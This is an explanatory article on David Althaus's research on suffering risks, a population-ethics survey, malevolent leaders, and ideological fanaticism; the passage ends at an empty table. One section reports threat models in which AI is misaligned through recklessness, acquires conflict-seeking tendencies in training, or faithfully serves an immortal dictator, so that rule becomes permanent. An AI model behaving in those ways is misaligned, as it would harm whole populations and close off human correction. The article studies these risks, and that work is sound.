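# David Althaus on malevolent actors, ideological fanaticism and the long-term future

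## Who is David Althaus, and how does he think happiness and suffering should be weighed?

David Althaus is a researcher in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the most effective ways of doing good. He studies how human values and personalities could make the far future go very badly. In 2018 he worked at the Foundational Research Institute, later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, and he was still there when he co-wrote a psychology paper that came out in 2022. His best-known essay, from 2020, is about malevolent people gaining power. He has since studied ideological fanaticism and helped run a survey on eternal punishment. He probably now works at Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that funds work on malevolent actors and fanatical ideologies, but this is an inference from matching figures. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote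 on behalf of a grant-maker that "planned to give around $30m this year", and according to the forum's wiki entry *Macroscopic Ventures*, the nonprofit gave around $30 million in 2025.

Several terms recur in Althaus's writing. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. An s-risk (short for suffering risk) is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond any that has existed so far. Althaus does not count even the suffering of wild animals on Earth, at its present scale, as an s-risk. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society at least as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Intent alignment is the property of an AI that tries to do what the people directing it want, even if they want something terrible. Lock-in is a state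 in which some values or rulers become permanently entrenched.

### Why survival is not enough

Althaus set out his basic position with Lukas Gloor in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They begin by objecting to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk, which covers both the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and any severe, lasting loss of what such life could achieve. Bostrom's definition, they argue, puts an empty planet and a galaxy full of misery in the same category, although on many people's values the second is far worse. They add that people often use the term to mean only extinction, which leaves the quality of the future out of the discussion.

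Vast suffering can also occur without an existential catastrophe. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy individuals, in which some event creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones, more than a million billion times the number of people alive today. There would still be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, so humanity would hardly have squandered its potential, and no existential catastrophe would have occurred.

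Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A few are utopias on almost anyone's values, the better ones hold vast happiness along with some serious suffering, and the bad ones hold suffering on an unprecedented scale. Preventing extinction buys more tickets from the same mix, while work on s-risks tries to remove the worst ones. Some projects do both, such as making the world more stable, but Althaus and Gloor also give an example where the aims conflict. Disaster shelters might save humanity from extinction but leave the survivors to rebuild with worse values and fiercer arms races.

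Althaus and Gloor think suffering on this scale would come mostly from indifference. A powerful AI with the wrong goals would try to settle space, because more resources help with nearly any goal. It might build fleets of worker minds or simulate whole Earths for research, and if those minds could suffer, it would accept that for the slightest benefit. In a conflict between a compassionate side and a callous one, the callous side could also threaten to create suffering in order to extort concessions. As precedents, they point to natural selection, which filled the world with suffering animals without any intent, and to factory farming, which came from better technology.

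Althaus and Gloor admit that each such scenario is speculative, but reply that only one of them has to happen. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there were ten independent routes to astronomical suffering and each had a 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. The same reasoning applies to happiness, since a careless AI might also create blissful minds by accident. Althaus and Gloor concede this in a footnote, but argue that far more arrangements of matter would amount to strong suffering than to anything people would value highly. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about what people value, and the paper contains no estimate of how likely any s-risk is.

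If extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, they think the expected future holds more happiness than suffering, plausibly quite a bit more. But they reject the ratio of 1,000,000 to 1 that some well-known effective altruists had given them in private, because nobody understands the far future well enough to justify such a number. They also note that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with enormous amounts of it, so the typical future may be a good deal worse than the average.

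They call s-risks neglected partly for psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about horrors and overestimate the likelihood of what they wish for. Working for human survival also benefits oneself and one's family, whereas the victims of an s-risk are remote and may be strange or small minds that evoke little empathy. When they last edited the paper, in 2019, they knew of no organisation besides the Center that focused mainly on s-risks. They also think the work is tractable, because avoiding the worst outcomes requires less precision than creating a utopia.

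The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. Althaus and Gloor grant that if the people in charge of the future care about both happiness and suffering, there may be more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. They urge people who worry about s-risks to cooperate with those who work to prevent extinction, and to attend to what could go wrong.

### Two ratios

In the same paper they state a condition: efforts to prevent extinction are good by your lights only if you expect more happiness per unit of suffering than you think it takes to make up for that suffering. Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, turned this into a framework with two numbers. A person's N-ratio (N for normative) is how much happiness they think is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Their E-ratio (E for expected) is how much happiness they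 expect the future to hold for each unit of suffering. The first is a matter of values and the second a forecast. (The post's summary and its body word the ratios in opposite directions; its examples fit the definitions used here.)

If a person expects the future to hold *H* units of happiness and *S* units of suffering, and has an N-ratio of *N*, then its value to them is *H* − *N* × *S*. Per unit of suffering, that is *E* − *N*, where *E* is their E-ratio, *H*/*S*. For someone with an N-ratio of 100 and an E-ratio of 10, the value is 10 − 100 = −90. The future is net negative to them, so they should favour work that reduces s-risks or otherwise improves the future without making it more probable. If their E-ratio is 1,000 instead, the value is 1,000 − 100 = +900, so extinction would be a great loss and preventing it looks much better.

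The sign alone does not settle what to work on, though. For the second person, raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 9 units, and removing a tenth of the suffering from a future that does arrive is worth 10. The choice then depends on which is easier (tractability) and who else is already doing it (neglectedness). Althaus lists both, along with trade between people with different values, among the things his two numbers leave out.

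Althaus proposes using thought experiments to measure a person's N-ratio. Suppose you could create a world in which *X* people live in a utopia and 100 others suffer extremely. What is the smallest *X* for which you would want to create it? A single answer reveals little, because answers depend heavily on the wording and on the kind of suffering. His hypothetical Anna would accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for a single hour of it. He therefore suggests giving thirty such dilemmas to a few hundred effective altruists and ranking the participants by their answers to each. If the people who demand the most happiness in some dilemmas also demand the most in the others, a general N-ratio is a real trait; otherwise, the concept needs to be divided into narrower ones.

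Althaus hoped the answers would be useful to both individuals and movements. Someone who answered "infinite" to twenty of the thirty questions and a billion to the rest would have good reason to work on s-risks, and a movement that knew how its members differ could look for compromises between them. A more exotic use comes from the idea, which some of Althaus's colleagues take seriously, that agents who reason alike could cooperate across a multiverse without ever communicating. That would require guessing what distant agents want, and human answers are the only sample available.

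The survey is meant to help people see what their own values imply. Althaus does not claim that it can settle how happiness and suffering should be weighed. Even if everyone on Earth answered "three to one", that ratio could be wrong. He treats each ratio as belonging to a particular person with particular values, and proposes no correct N-ratio. He also doubts how far anyone should move towards other people's moral intuitions just because others hold them.

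Althaus worries more about the sceptic who thinks respondents simply make the numbers up, and he grants that this sceptic "has a point". But people who want to shape the future must choose somehow, and he thinks that inventing numbers for many separate cases and reasoning from them often introduces less bias than "pulling one's entire decision out of thin air". This is a decent defence of people who have thought about these questions for years. It is a weaker defence of people whose answers would change within weeks, and Althaus expects there to be many of them.

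### What ordinary Americans answered

The large study that followed, *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), put questions of this kind to ordinary Americans in nine online experiments. Caviola and Althaus worked with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen and the psychologist Geoffrey Goodwin. The abstract gives 5,776 participants, but the numbers recruited for the nine experiments add up to 4,776, and the analyses cover 4,191 after exclusions.

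Three experiments tested how people weigh happiness against suffering. Participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some happy and the rest unhappy, and said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. In the first, the happy people constantly felt something like falling in love and the unhappy ones something like torture. In the second, the researchers varied the intensity of the feelings on a scale from −100 to +100. In the third, they told participants that the two kinds of experience were exactly equal in intensity, and that a person who had an hour of each would call the two hours neutral overall.

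| Happy people feel | Unhappy people feel | Average share of happy people required | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like falling in love | Like torture | 76% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness | Extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness | Extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness | Mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness | Mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild happiness | Mild suffering, explicitly equal in intensity | 62% | 1.6 |

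In every version, the average participant wanted more happy people than unhappy ones. The last row matters most because it is evidence against the simplest explanation, that people just imagine torture as stronger than love. Even so, the most common answer there was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight. When the researchers asked about the hours of one life instead of the people in a population, they got nearly the same averages.

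The fourth row is a reason not to treat participants' answers as precise exchange rates between happiness and unhappiness. On the scale they saw, extreme happiness is 100 steps above neutral and very mild unhappiness is one step below, so someone who weighted the steps equally would need about 1% of the people to be happy. Participants asked for 62%. They responded to intensity, but far less than in proportion to it.

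Caviola and colleagues put these N-ratios at roughly 1.5 to 3, which is low if taken at face value. Someone with an N-ratio of 3 would consider the future net positive if their E-ratio were above 3. So the average American's weighting gives no special reason to prioritize s-risks over extinction. But the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In preliminary studies, the same researchers used a question close to one Althaus had proposed in 2018. They asked participants how much happiness it would take for them to push a button creating such a population, and participants demanded more. In an older pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, 14 people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and other people a minute of equally intense pleasure. All but one said that no number of people receiving the pleasure would be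 enough.

In two further experiments, participants judged adding an extremely happy person to the world to be about as good as adding an extremely unhappy person is bad. This conflicts with a view many philosophers hold, called the asymmetry, that adding a miserable person is bad but adding a happy person is morally neutral. Jan Narveson expressed the second part by saying that we are "neutral about making happy people". Participants rated changes to a world of a million neutral people on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 as the midpoint. Adding the happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding the unhappy person scored 3.08. The pattern held when the world started out empty and when it started with ten billion people. It surprised the researchers, who had expected suffering to count for more here too. They suggest that people judge a change to a population differently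 from a whole population.

### Totals, averages and a strange preference

The last four experiments compared totalism, which ranks populations by their total happiness minus suffering, with averagism, which ranks them by the average per person. Caviola and colleagues found that people hold both views to some extent.

With average happiness fixed, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000. This preference weakened as the numbers grew and then reversed, so that they slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, even though the researchers had ruled out overcrowding and offered several Earth-like planets. With unhappy populations, participants preferred the smaller one more strongly as the numbers grew. These results bear on longtermism more directly than the 3-to-1 figure does, because participants gave little weight to an astronomical number of extra happy lives but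 continued to care about extra miserable ones. Several participants mentioned crowding in their comments, however, so they may not have accepted the premise that it was ruled out.

When total happiness was fixed, participants favoured the higher average, for instance 4,000 people at +60 over 6,000 people at +40. When a higher total meant a lower average, they accepted the lower average only up to a point. They preferred 100,000 people at +90 to 1,000 people at +100 and were about indifferent when the larger group was at +70. When the larger group was at +50, they chose the smaller one, even if the larger one had a billion people.

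The oddest result came from the final experiment, where participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, with one that had the same 1,000 and another 1,000 at −90. The second contains nearly twice as much suffering, but its average is −95 instead of −100, and on average participants leaned towards calling it better. They leaned further that way when the extra people were at −10. Across the whole experiment, participants whom the researchers told to think hard were less drawn to averages. When asked in the abstract, participants said it was bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if they were less unhappy than the current average. This suggests that few of them believe in averagism as a principle, although they favoured the population with less suffering per person when comparing two as wholes.

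### How far to trust the answers

Caviola and colleagues warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from their findings, because they regard some of the participants' answers as unreasonable. They asked which outcomes are better, not what anyone should do. They considered only happiness and suffering, although many people would say that Van Gogh's life was worth living however miserable he was. They also worded the question differently in different experiments. They think that many people, after reflection, may support a broadly totalist view on which future generations matter enormously, but they say it is too early to draw practical implications.

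In July 2025 The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of this paper. Bruers, Evaluator 2 and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the first evaluator rated it highly and the second was moderately favourable. The first evaluator, Stijn Bruers (2025), made the sharpest criticism in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, where he argues that the researchers overlooked one way of resolving their contradictory results. David Reinstein, who summarised both evaluations, explains that when the researchers asked what share of happy people would make a world "overall positive", a cautious person might have named a figure well above the tipping point. If they had asked what share of unhappy people would make it "overall negative", the same person might have named an equally high figure. If so, people weigh happiness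 and suffering equally, and the experiments on adding one person no longer conflict with the rest. Bruers also has only weak confidence that people reject the asymmetry, since he expects their answers to depend on which other populations they can choose from.

In *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, Evaluator 2 (2025), an anonymous economist, argues that the utilitarian framework leaves out crucial parts of a good human life. The evaluator also suspects that some participants answered more or less at random because they had no better way to respond. Some evidence supports this, since only 47% of participants in the experiment with equal totals recognised that the totals were equal. But the pattern was the same among those who got all the sums right, so confusion alone probably doesn't explain it. The evaluator also objects to the phrase "people believe", because an average of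 many different moral views may be nobody's view. That objection is fair for the equal-intensity question, where the mean answer was about 62% but the most common answer was 51%.

Reinstein searched for later studies that build on the paper and found none. All the participants lived in the United States. It would be cheap to run the study in another country, or to ask the reversed question.

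## Why would malevolent people in power endanger the long-term future?

In 2016 Althaus and Gloor expected astronomical suffering to come mostly from indifference. Four years later Althaus turned to people who crave power and care little about others, or who enjoy hurting them. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that very callous, manipulative or cruel people often gain power, and that some who did so in the twentieth century had a large part in its worst atrocities. They also argue that such leaders make war, tyranny and distrust more likely, which makes the whole future worse, and that advanced technology, especially AI, could make the damage far larger and perhaps permanent. Some of these claims have much more evidence behind them than others.

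### What counts as malevolence

By a malevolent person, Althaus and Baumann mean someone with clear signs of at least some highly elevated Dark Tetrad traits. Psychologists use that name for four overlapping traits:

- Machiavellianism is a habit of manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality and an obsession with power or wealth.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with an excessive need for admiration, little empathy and an obsession with fame or power.
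- Psychopathy combines boldness, callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt, and with antisocial behaviour such as violence and crime.
- Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain.

The Dark Triad is the same group of traits without sadism. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (Muris, Merckelbach, Otgaar and colleagues, 2017) pooled earlier research on the triad and found that its three traits correlate substantially with one another and are somewhat more common among men.

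In 2018 the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that a single general factor, which they called the Dark Factor, or D, lies behind all such traits. D is a tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly, even when (or because) this harms others, while holding beliefs that justify doing so. Scientific American's *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018) compares it to general intelligence, since people who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the rest, just as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the others. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the researchers behind D explain that psychologists had named so many separate traits because one person attacks others out of poor impulse control, another to get something, and a third for fun. D is supposed to be what these people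 have in common. It doesn't capture everything, since a person can be far more extreme in sadism than in D.

Althaus and Baumann treat malevolence as a matter of degree. Many people flatter their boss or enjoy a political opponent's mishap, but very few would enjoy watching torture or would kill an old friend to secure their position. *What is malevolence?* (2024), a follow-up by Althaus and two colleagues, gives a practical reason for thinking in degrees. Anyone who thinks that people are either wholly malevolent or not at all may take one sincere act of kindness as proof that someone is safe.

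### Why self-control makes it worse

Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous malevolent people are probably those who can control their impulses. They explain this with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a standard instrument whose 20 items fall into two factors. Factor 1 covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and factor 2 covers impulsivity, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. People who score high on both are likely to end up in trouble, but those who score high on factor 1 and low on factor 2 can plan for decades, keep up a pleasant front and stay out of prison.

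This makes the argument harder to test. Much research on psychopaths uses prison inmates, so the evidence is thinnest for malevolent people who could lead a country. It is somewhat reassuring that the two factors of psychopathy tend to occur together. *What is malevolence?* points out that the impulsive factor correlates with imprisonment, psychiatric admission and homelessness, all of which make it harder to gain power.

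Controlled people are also hard to spot. Churchill once said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, and added, "But I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin". Althaus and Baumann allow that some remarks of this kind may have been diplomacy. In one study, 91 leaders of organisations and 264 of their subordinates rated the leaders' psychopathic traits, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.26. The subordinates may have missed the traits, or the leaders may have misjudged themselves or lied. Any of these would make it harder to identify dangerous people.

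### How common are such people, and do they rise?

The 2020 essay contains few figures on how common the traits are. *What is malevolence?* supplies many.

| Measure | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, all instruments combined | 11,497 adults in Western countries | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy, Psychopathy Checklist-Revised only | General adult population | 1.2% |
| Psychopathy, all instruments combined | Managers, executives and some other professional groups | 12.9% |
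| Narcissistic personality disorder, at least one symptom causing dysfunction | 43,093 US adults | 6.2% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, every counted symptom causing distress or impairment | The same US survey | 1.0% |
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of going to hell with them | Over 37,000 people in more than 30 countries | 16.7% |
| Would take a punch so that someone they dislike gets two | The same international survey | 21.1% |

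The estimates vary several-fold depending on the definition, and the 4.5% has a confidence interval from 1.6% to 7.9%. Someone who agrees with one nasty statement also isn't necessarily a sadist, since they might read "some people" and think of a violent former husband. A stricter test is the average over all 16 statements in the Dark Factor questionnaire. About 3% of those who take it online average at least 4 out of 5, which means they agree with the dark statements and disagree with the kind ones. Althaus and his colleagues would find such answers concerning in anyone with significant influence over transformative AI.

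Even 3% is enough for their argument. Suppose that twenty people, no worse than the general population, end up with great influence over such a technology. The chance that at least one of them belongs to that 3% is 1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or about 46%. One such person may be unable to do much harm if the other nineteen object.

Althaus and his colleagues expect powerful people to be more malevolent than average, though the evidence for this is patchier. Candidates for German state parliaments scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on D than German students did, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is a large gap, but it comes from a six-item self-report, and students are an odd group to compare politicians with. A longitudinal study of 1,526 people found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising others at work. The traits themselves also give some reason to expect a link with power. Narcissists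 crave status and often make a good first impression, Machiavellians plan ahead, and callous people have more options because they rule out fewer as wrong.

The 2020 essay's evidence is mostly historical. Althaus and Baumann name Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Mussolini, Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and Ceaușescu among the dictators with clearly elevated dark traits. These examples show that such people can come to rule a country, which is enough for the argument, but not how often they do, because there is no matching count of autocrats without the traits.

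### Was it their personalities?

Hitler presided over the Holocaust, Stalin over the Great Terror and Mao over the Great Leap Forward. Althaus and Baumann also describe behaviour that seems to go beyond what was needed to keep power. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered that their loved ones watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the hanging of the 1944 plotters filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film again and again.

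Historians and journalists may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm, and overlook the same traits in leaders who did good. Althaus and Baumann raise this problem in a footnote and say that a more rigorous analysis would be valuable but difficult. The problem is serious because testing whether malevolent rulers do more harm requires a measure of malevolence that doesn't depend on the harm, and nobody has a good one for dead dictators.

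Power also corrupts. If ruling without limits makes most people crueller, Stalin's cruelty in 1937 is weaker evidence of what he was like when he joined the Bolsheviks. Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt and that situations matter a great deal, but reply that psychologists now think behaviour depends on both the situation and the person. They add that lawless conditions are harmful partly because they select for personality, since people who are reluctant to murder and betray tend to lose to people who aren't.

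The best evidence that a ruler's personality matters is the contrast between rulers in similar systems. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum had a good reply. After Stalin died, the Soviet elite overthrew Beria, the head of the secret police, and ended up with Khrushchev, who promised to stop the political killings. On this view, Khrushchev was milder partly because the men around him were tired of terror.

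The same critic drew on *The Dictator's Handbook*, in which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith explain autocrats' behavior by their incentives. A dictator needs the support of a small group of generals and officials, so he rewards them at everyone else's expense. Purges and rival security forces are standard ways of preventing a coup, whatever the ruler's personality. As an example, the critic cited James Vreeland's data on 109 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996, which showed that torture was more common in those that allowed several parties than in those that allowed none. If sadistic rulers were the main cause of torture, one might expect the most closed regimes to torture most.

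Another participant looked up the average torture scores and found 3.1 with parties and 2.8 without, a gap of about 30% of a standard deviation. The critic agreed that this leaves plenty of room for the ruler's character to matter. Fear of a coup doesn't explain killing millions of people who were in no position to stage one. Personality also affects who seeks a job that may require murder, and who resigns rather than start shooting. The critic eventually granted that keeping malevolent people out of such offices would be a big gain even if institutions explain most political killing.

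Another objection was numerical. Suppose the three great atrocities each required a ruler in the top 1% for dark traits. If rulers were drawn at random from the population, the chance of getting three in a row would be one in a million, which suggests that something is wrong with the theory. Someone replied that rulers are not drawn at random. If violent politics favours such people by 99 to 1, they win about half the time, and the chance of three in a row rises to one in eight. The objector also came to accept that the calculation must account for how many autocrats there have been. The exchange doesn't establish the real numbers, but it shows how much the essay's case depends on strong selection for these traits.

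Althaus and Baumann concede that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger impact on history than individual personalities, and could be the greater danger in future. They write about personality anyway, partly because tens of millions of people already oppose such ideologies or work for political stability. They also cite studies in which dark traits predict support for political violence and extremism. These findings are correlations, and holding a violent creed might itself make people more callous. But Althaus and Baumann think that personality mainly influences belief, rather than the reverse, because personality is harder to change.

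The two can coexist in one person. Stalin risked prison and exile for communism when its victory looked unlikely, and *What is malevolence?* takes this as a sign that he believed in it. Their last argument is an analogy with ordinary crime: psychopathy is a strong predictor of homicide, so it would be strange if such traits played no causal role in killing on a large scale. That seems right, but "some role" is a modest conclusion. (Althaus later gave ideology a long essay of its own.)

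### From bad rulers to a bad future

A tyrant can kill millions without affecting the long-term future, so Althaus and Baumann explain the link through what they call broad risk factors, conditions that make many different disasters more likely. They suspect that malevolent leaders spread extremism, raise the risk of war between great powers, and behave recklessly in crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Such leaders might also help a global totalitarian regime form, or damage trust and public debate at home through corruption, censorship and lies. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *Risks from malevolent actors*, likewise classes malevolence as a risk factor rather than a distinct kind of risk.

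Some of the supporting evidence is fairly direct, such as a study finding that US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. Other evidence is less direct. There is evidence that scandals lower trust in government, but Althaus and Baumann are guessing that malevolent politicians cause more scandals. They call the evidence for these connections "fairly weak" and say they are only somewhat confident in the connections.

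Long-run effects are even harder to determine, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Althaus and Baumann suggest that without Stalin and Mao, a communist China would have been less likely, and a different China might have had better relations with the United States, reducing the danger of war or an AI arms race. But they also mention that the Second World War led to the United Nations, which may have made the world more stable.

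### What AI would add

Althaus and Baumann describe four ways in which malevolent people with access to transformative AI could bring about an existential catastrophe or an s-risk.

The most mundane reason is recklessness, which can be dangerous even without cruelty. Psychopathic traits in particular are associated with extreme risk-taking, so a malevolent person running an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. That could produce an AI that doesn't do what anyone wants.

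Malevolent leaders could also make conflicts more likely to escalate, because people with dark traits seem readier to threaten others and less interested in peaceful bargaining. Their AI systems might acquire the same tendencies. The evidence on personality comes from much smaller settings, such as a study in which all three Dark Triad traits correlated with "hard tactics" at work, including threats of punishment. It is therefore limited evidence of how such people would act in a standoff between powers armed with advanced AI.

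Sadism is another danger. A cruel ruler today can hurt only as many people as his police can reach, but advanced technology might let a sadist cause suffering on an unprecedented scale.

The fourth possibility is permanent rule. Althaus and Baumann ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an AI that faithfully obeys him and the technology to upload his mind to a computer, so that he never has to die. His rule would be an existential catastrophe, because it would close off every better future. It would also be a grave s-risk, with nobody left to restrain him. The dictator would be so dangerous because his AI has intent alignment, which would have prevented the accident in the reckless project.

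This is the strongest part of the essay, and the institutional theory of dictatorship makes it stronger. Dictators have had to keep their generals content, and a dictator's death has given the survivors a chance to change course, as Stalin's did. An immortal ruler whose AI could do the generals' work would be free of both constraints. The scenario is speculative, as Althaus and Baumann say of all such scenarios. But it requires only one malevolent person in power and technology that works, so it doesn't depend on the weak evidence about scandals and trust.

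In 2023 Jim Buhler, who writes about s-risks, described some less obvious ways that malevolent control of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) could lead to disaster. An AI might refine a person's mildly malevolent values into something worse, or a botched attempt to give it such values might have terrible results. Failing to give an AI good values may lose most of what makes a future worth having. Terrible outcomes are easier to reach than good ones, so a failed attempt to give it Hitler's values could still lead to one. Buhler also thought that malevolent rulers would try harder than others to make their values last. The Nazis spoke of a Thousand-Year Reich, and the pharaoh Akhenaten tried to erase the other gods. Akhenaten's religion faded after his death, but an AI might have preserved it.

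Buhler was unsure whether this makes malevolence a priority. Ordinary security and AI governance might stop many malevolent people without singling them out. AI systems might also develop a preference for conflict in training without any malevolent human involved, and publicity about the danger might inspire someone to cause harm. He also questioned the focus on the Dark Tetrad, since stubborn pride or an unforgiving temper could be just as dangerous in a race to build AGI. The 2020 essay counts spitefulness as part of the Dark Factor, but the factor would not cover a proud leader without significant dark traits.

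### How readers took it

The essay drew 96 comments on the forum, many of them admiring. Several readers feared witch hunts, in which ruthless people would accuse their rivals of malevolence. One commenter doubted that sadism was worse for the long-term future than the Dark Triad, arguing that Hitler had been rather cautious about the risk that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, that Stalin had avoided a third world war, and that open sadism tends to provoke opposition. The authors' side agreed that it is unclear whether sadism is worse, and judged that Machiavellianism and narcissism were more pronounced than sadism in both men. They disagreed that Hitler was cautious, since he wanted to destroy much of Germany in the last months of the war and might well have used nuclear weapons if he had had them.

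Much of this disagreement goes away when the kinds of risk are considered separately. A vain, reckless leader may be worse than a careful sadist when the risk is accidents or wars, but sadism could determine how much people suffer under a permanent dictatorship. Buhler has since raised a doubt about the dictatorship case. In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (2025), he suggests that sadism may go along with traits that make agents worse at surviving and keeping control. Weakening sadism might then leave more agents in the future, with more chances for conflict between them. His argument is very speculative, as is much of the work it responds to.

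The same discussion also covered why people follow leaders with traits they would hate in a colleague. Perhaps ruthless people get more done, in which case a movement that excludes them may lose to one that doesn't. Excluding them would then be a bit like unilateral nuclear disarmament. Or perhaps they are parasites who are good at taking credit, and any group would be better off without them. Nobody in the discussion had evidence to decide between these explanations.

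In 2022 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours called risks from malevolent actors a potential highest priority area. By May 2026 it had rated its profile *Risks from malevolent actors* "Sometimes recommended" and labelled it exploratory. It explained that work on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knew of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priorities. In July 2026 the site's menu listed extreme power concentration among the core problems but did not include malevolent actors among the headline entries. A small group that seizes control with AI is a danger whatever its members are like, although their characters would matter a great deal to everyone living under them.

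## Why did Althaus turn from personality to ideological fanaticism?

Althaus and Baumann had granted in 2020 that ideology might be a greater danger than personality. Althaus explained in a forum note what worried him about fanatical ideologies. A sadist enjoys hurting people, but a fanatic may believe that it is morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, and may count everyone who rejects his ideology as a wrongdoer, which for any given ideology is most of humanity. Althaus and his co-authors later treated the subject at length in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, published in February 2026.

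The new essay also departs from Althaus's 2016 view that astronomical suffering would come mostly from indifference. He and his co-authors now think that deliberate harm plausibly accounts for most of the expected badness of the future. They reason that as technology improves, fewer bad things happen by accident, so the future depends more on what powerful people want for its own sake. Deaths from infection and starvation, for example, have fallen a long way since 1800. Factory farming, which Althaus cited in 2016 as an example of suffering caused by better technology, fits this reasoning badly. When a reader raised a similar worry about wild animals, Althaus replied that people who love nature don't want the animals to suffer, so they might accept removing the suffering and keeping the rest. A fanatic who wants his enemies to suffer would reject that kind of compromise.

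### The fanatical triad

Ideological fanaticism, as the essay defines it, combines three things, which its authors call the fanatical triad:

- Dogmatic certainty: the fanatic has found an infallible authority, such as a holy book, a party or a leader, and treats doubt as evil. The Nazi politician Rudolf Hess declared that "the Führer is always right".
- Manichean tribalism: humanity consists of a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". The enemy can include people who disagree about details, as when Stalin had Trotskyists shot.
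- Readiness to use any means: the stakes are so high that lying, torture and mass murder become permissible, or even admirable.

The most dangerous fanatics are high on all three. A "Bayesian Nazi", who changed his mind when the evidence changed, could be argued out of Nazism. Someone without the hatred has no motive for mass harm, and someone who hates but won't use violence does much less damage. Strong moral conviction alone doesn't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he listened to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

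The authors prefer "fanaticism" to "extremism" because "extremism" usually refers to fringe movements, and they also worry about ideologies that win mainstream support and take control of a state. Some psychologists who study extremism share this concern. In *When Extreme Goes Mainstream*, Moskalenko and Kruglanski (2026) argue that Western institutions, media and culture increasingly reward extreme commitment and penalise moderation.

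Much earlier work on these dangers dealt with political systems, especially totalitarianism. Althaus and his co-authors give two reasons for studying a mindset instead. First, they think the mindset usually precedes the system. Hitler showed all three parts of the triad in *Mein Kampf*, years before he took power, and Lenin was calling for a "bloody war of extermination" in 1906. People who think that much of humanity deserves extermination can hardly let those they condemn vote, so they build a system that excludes them. The second reason is AI. Until now a small group has needed a state to do enormous harm, but a fanatic with an obedient superintelligence might not, so the danger could exist even in a world without totalitarian governments.

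### Fanatics and malevolent actors

Malevolent actors, the subject of the 2020 essay, mostly look after themselves, but many fanatics will die for their cause, and many commit atrocities out of sincere moral conviction. This difference affects how each might use great power. A selfish ruler is often opportunistic, so other people can perhaps buy him off. Althaus and his co-authors also note that many people with dark traits wish they didn't have them, whereas a fanatic is more likely to approve of his own values on reflection. A fanatic's ambitions may also be larger, since a selfish person might be content with a galaxy or two but a moral cause can require the whole universe.

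Malevolent personality traits and ideological fanaticism often go together in leaders, as they did in Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot. Narcissism may help someone to found an ideology, and callousness helps him to lead its followers through a civil war. The ideology then brings him millions of devoted followers who can't see what he is like and whom he wouldn't attract by ruthlessness alone. Many followers are ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, and some are opportunists or just going along with the group.

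### Counting the dead

The historical case rests on a count of intentional mass killings since 1800. Althaus and his co-authors list 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten worst account for 181 million of these, or 68%, and they judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten. Those eight include the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, in which a self-proclaimed messiah led a holy war, and the killings under Stalin and Mao. They attribute the other two, the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, mainly to great-power rivalry and greed respectively.

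They then sorted the events with more than 500,000 deaths, which add up to 253 million, by who did the killing.

| Responsible for the killing | Deaths | Share of 253 million |
|---|---|---|
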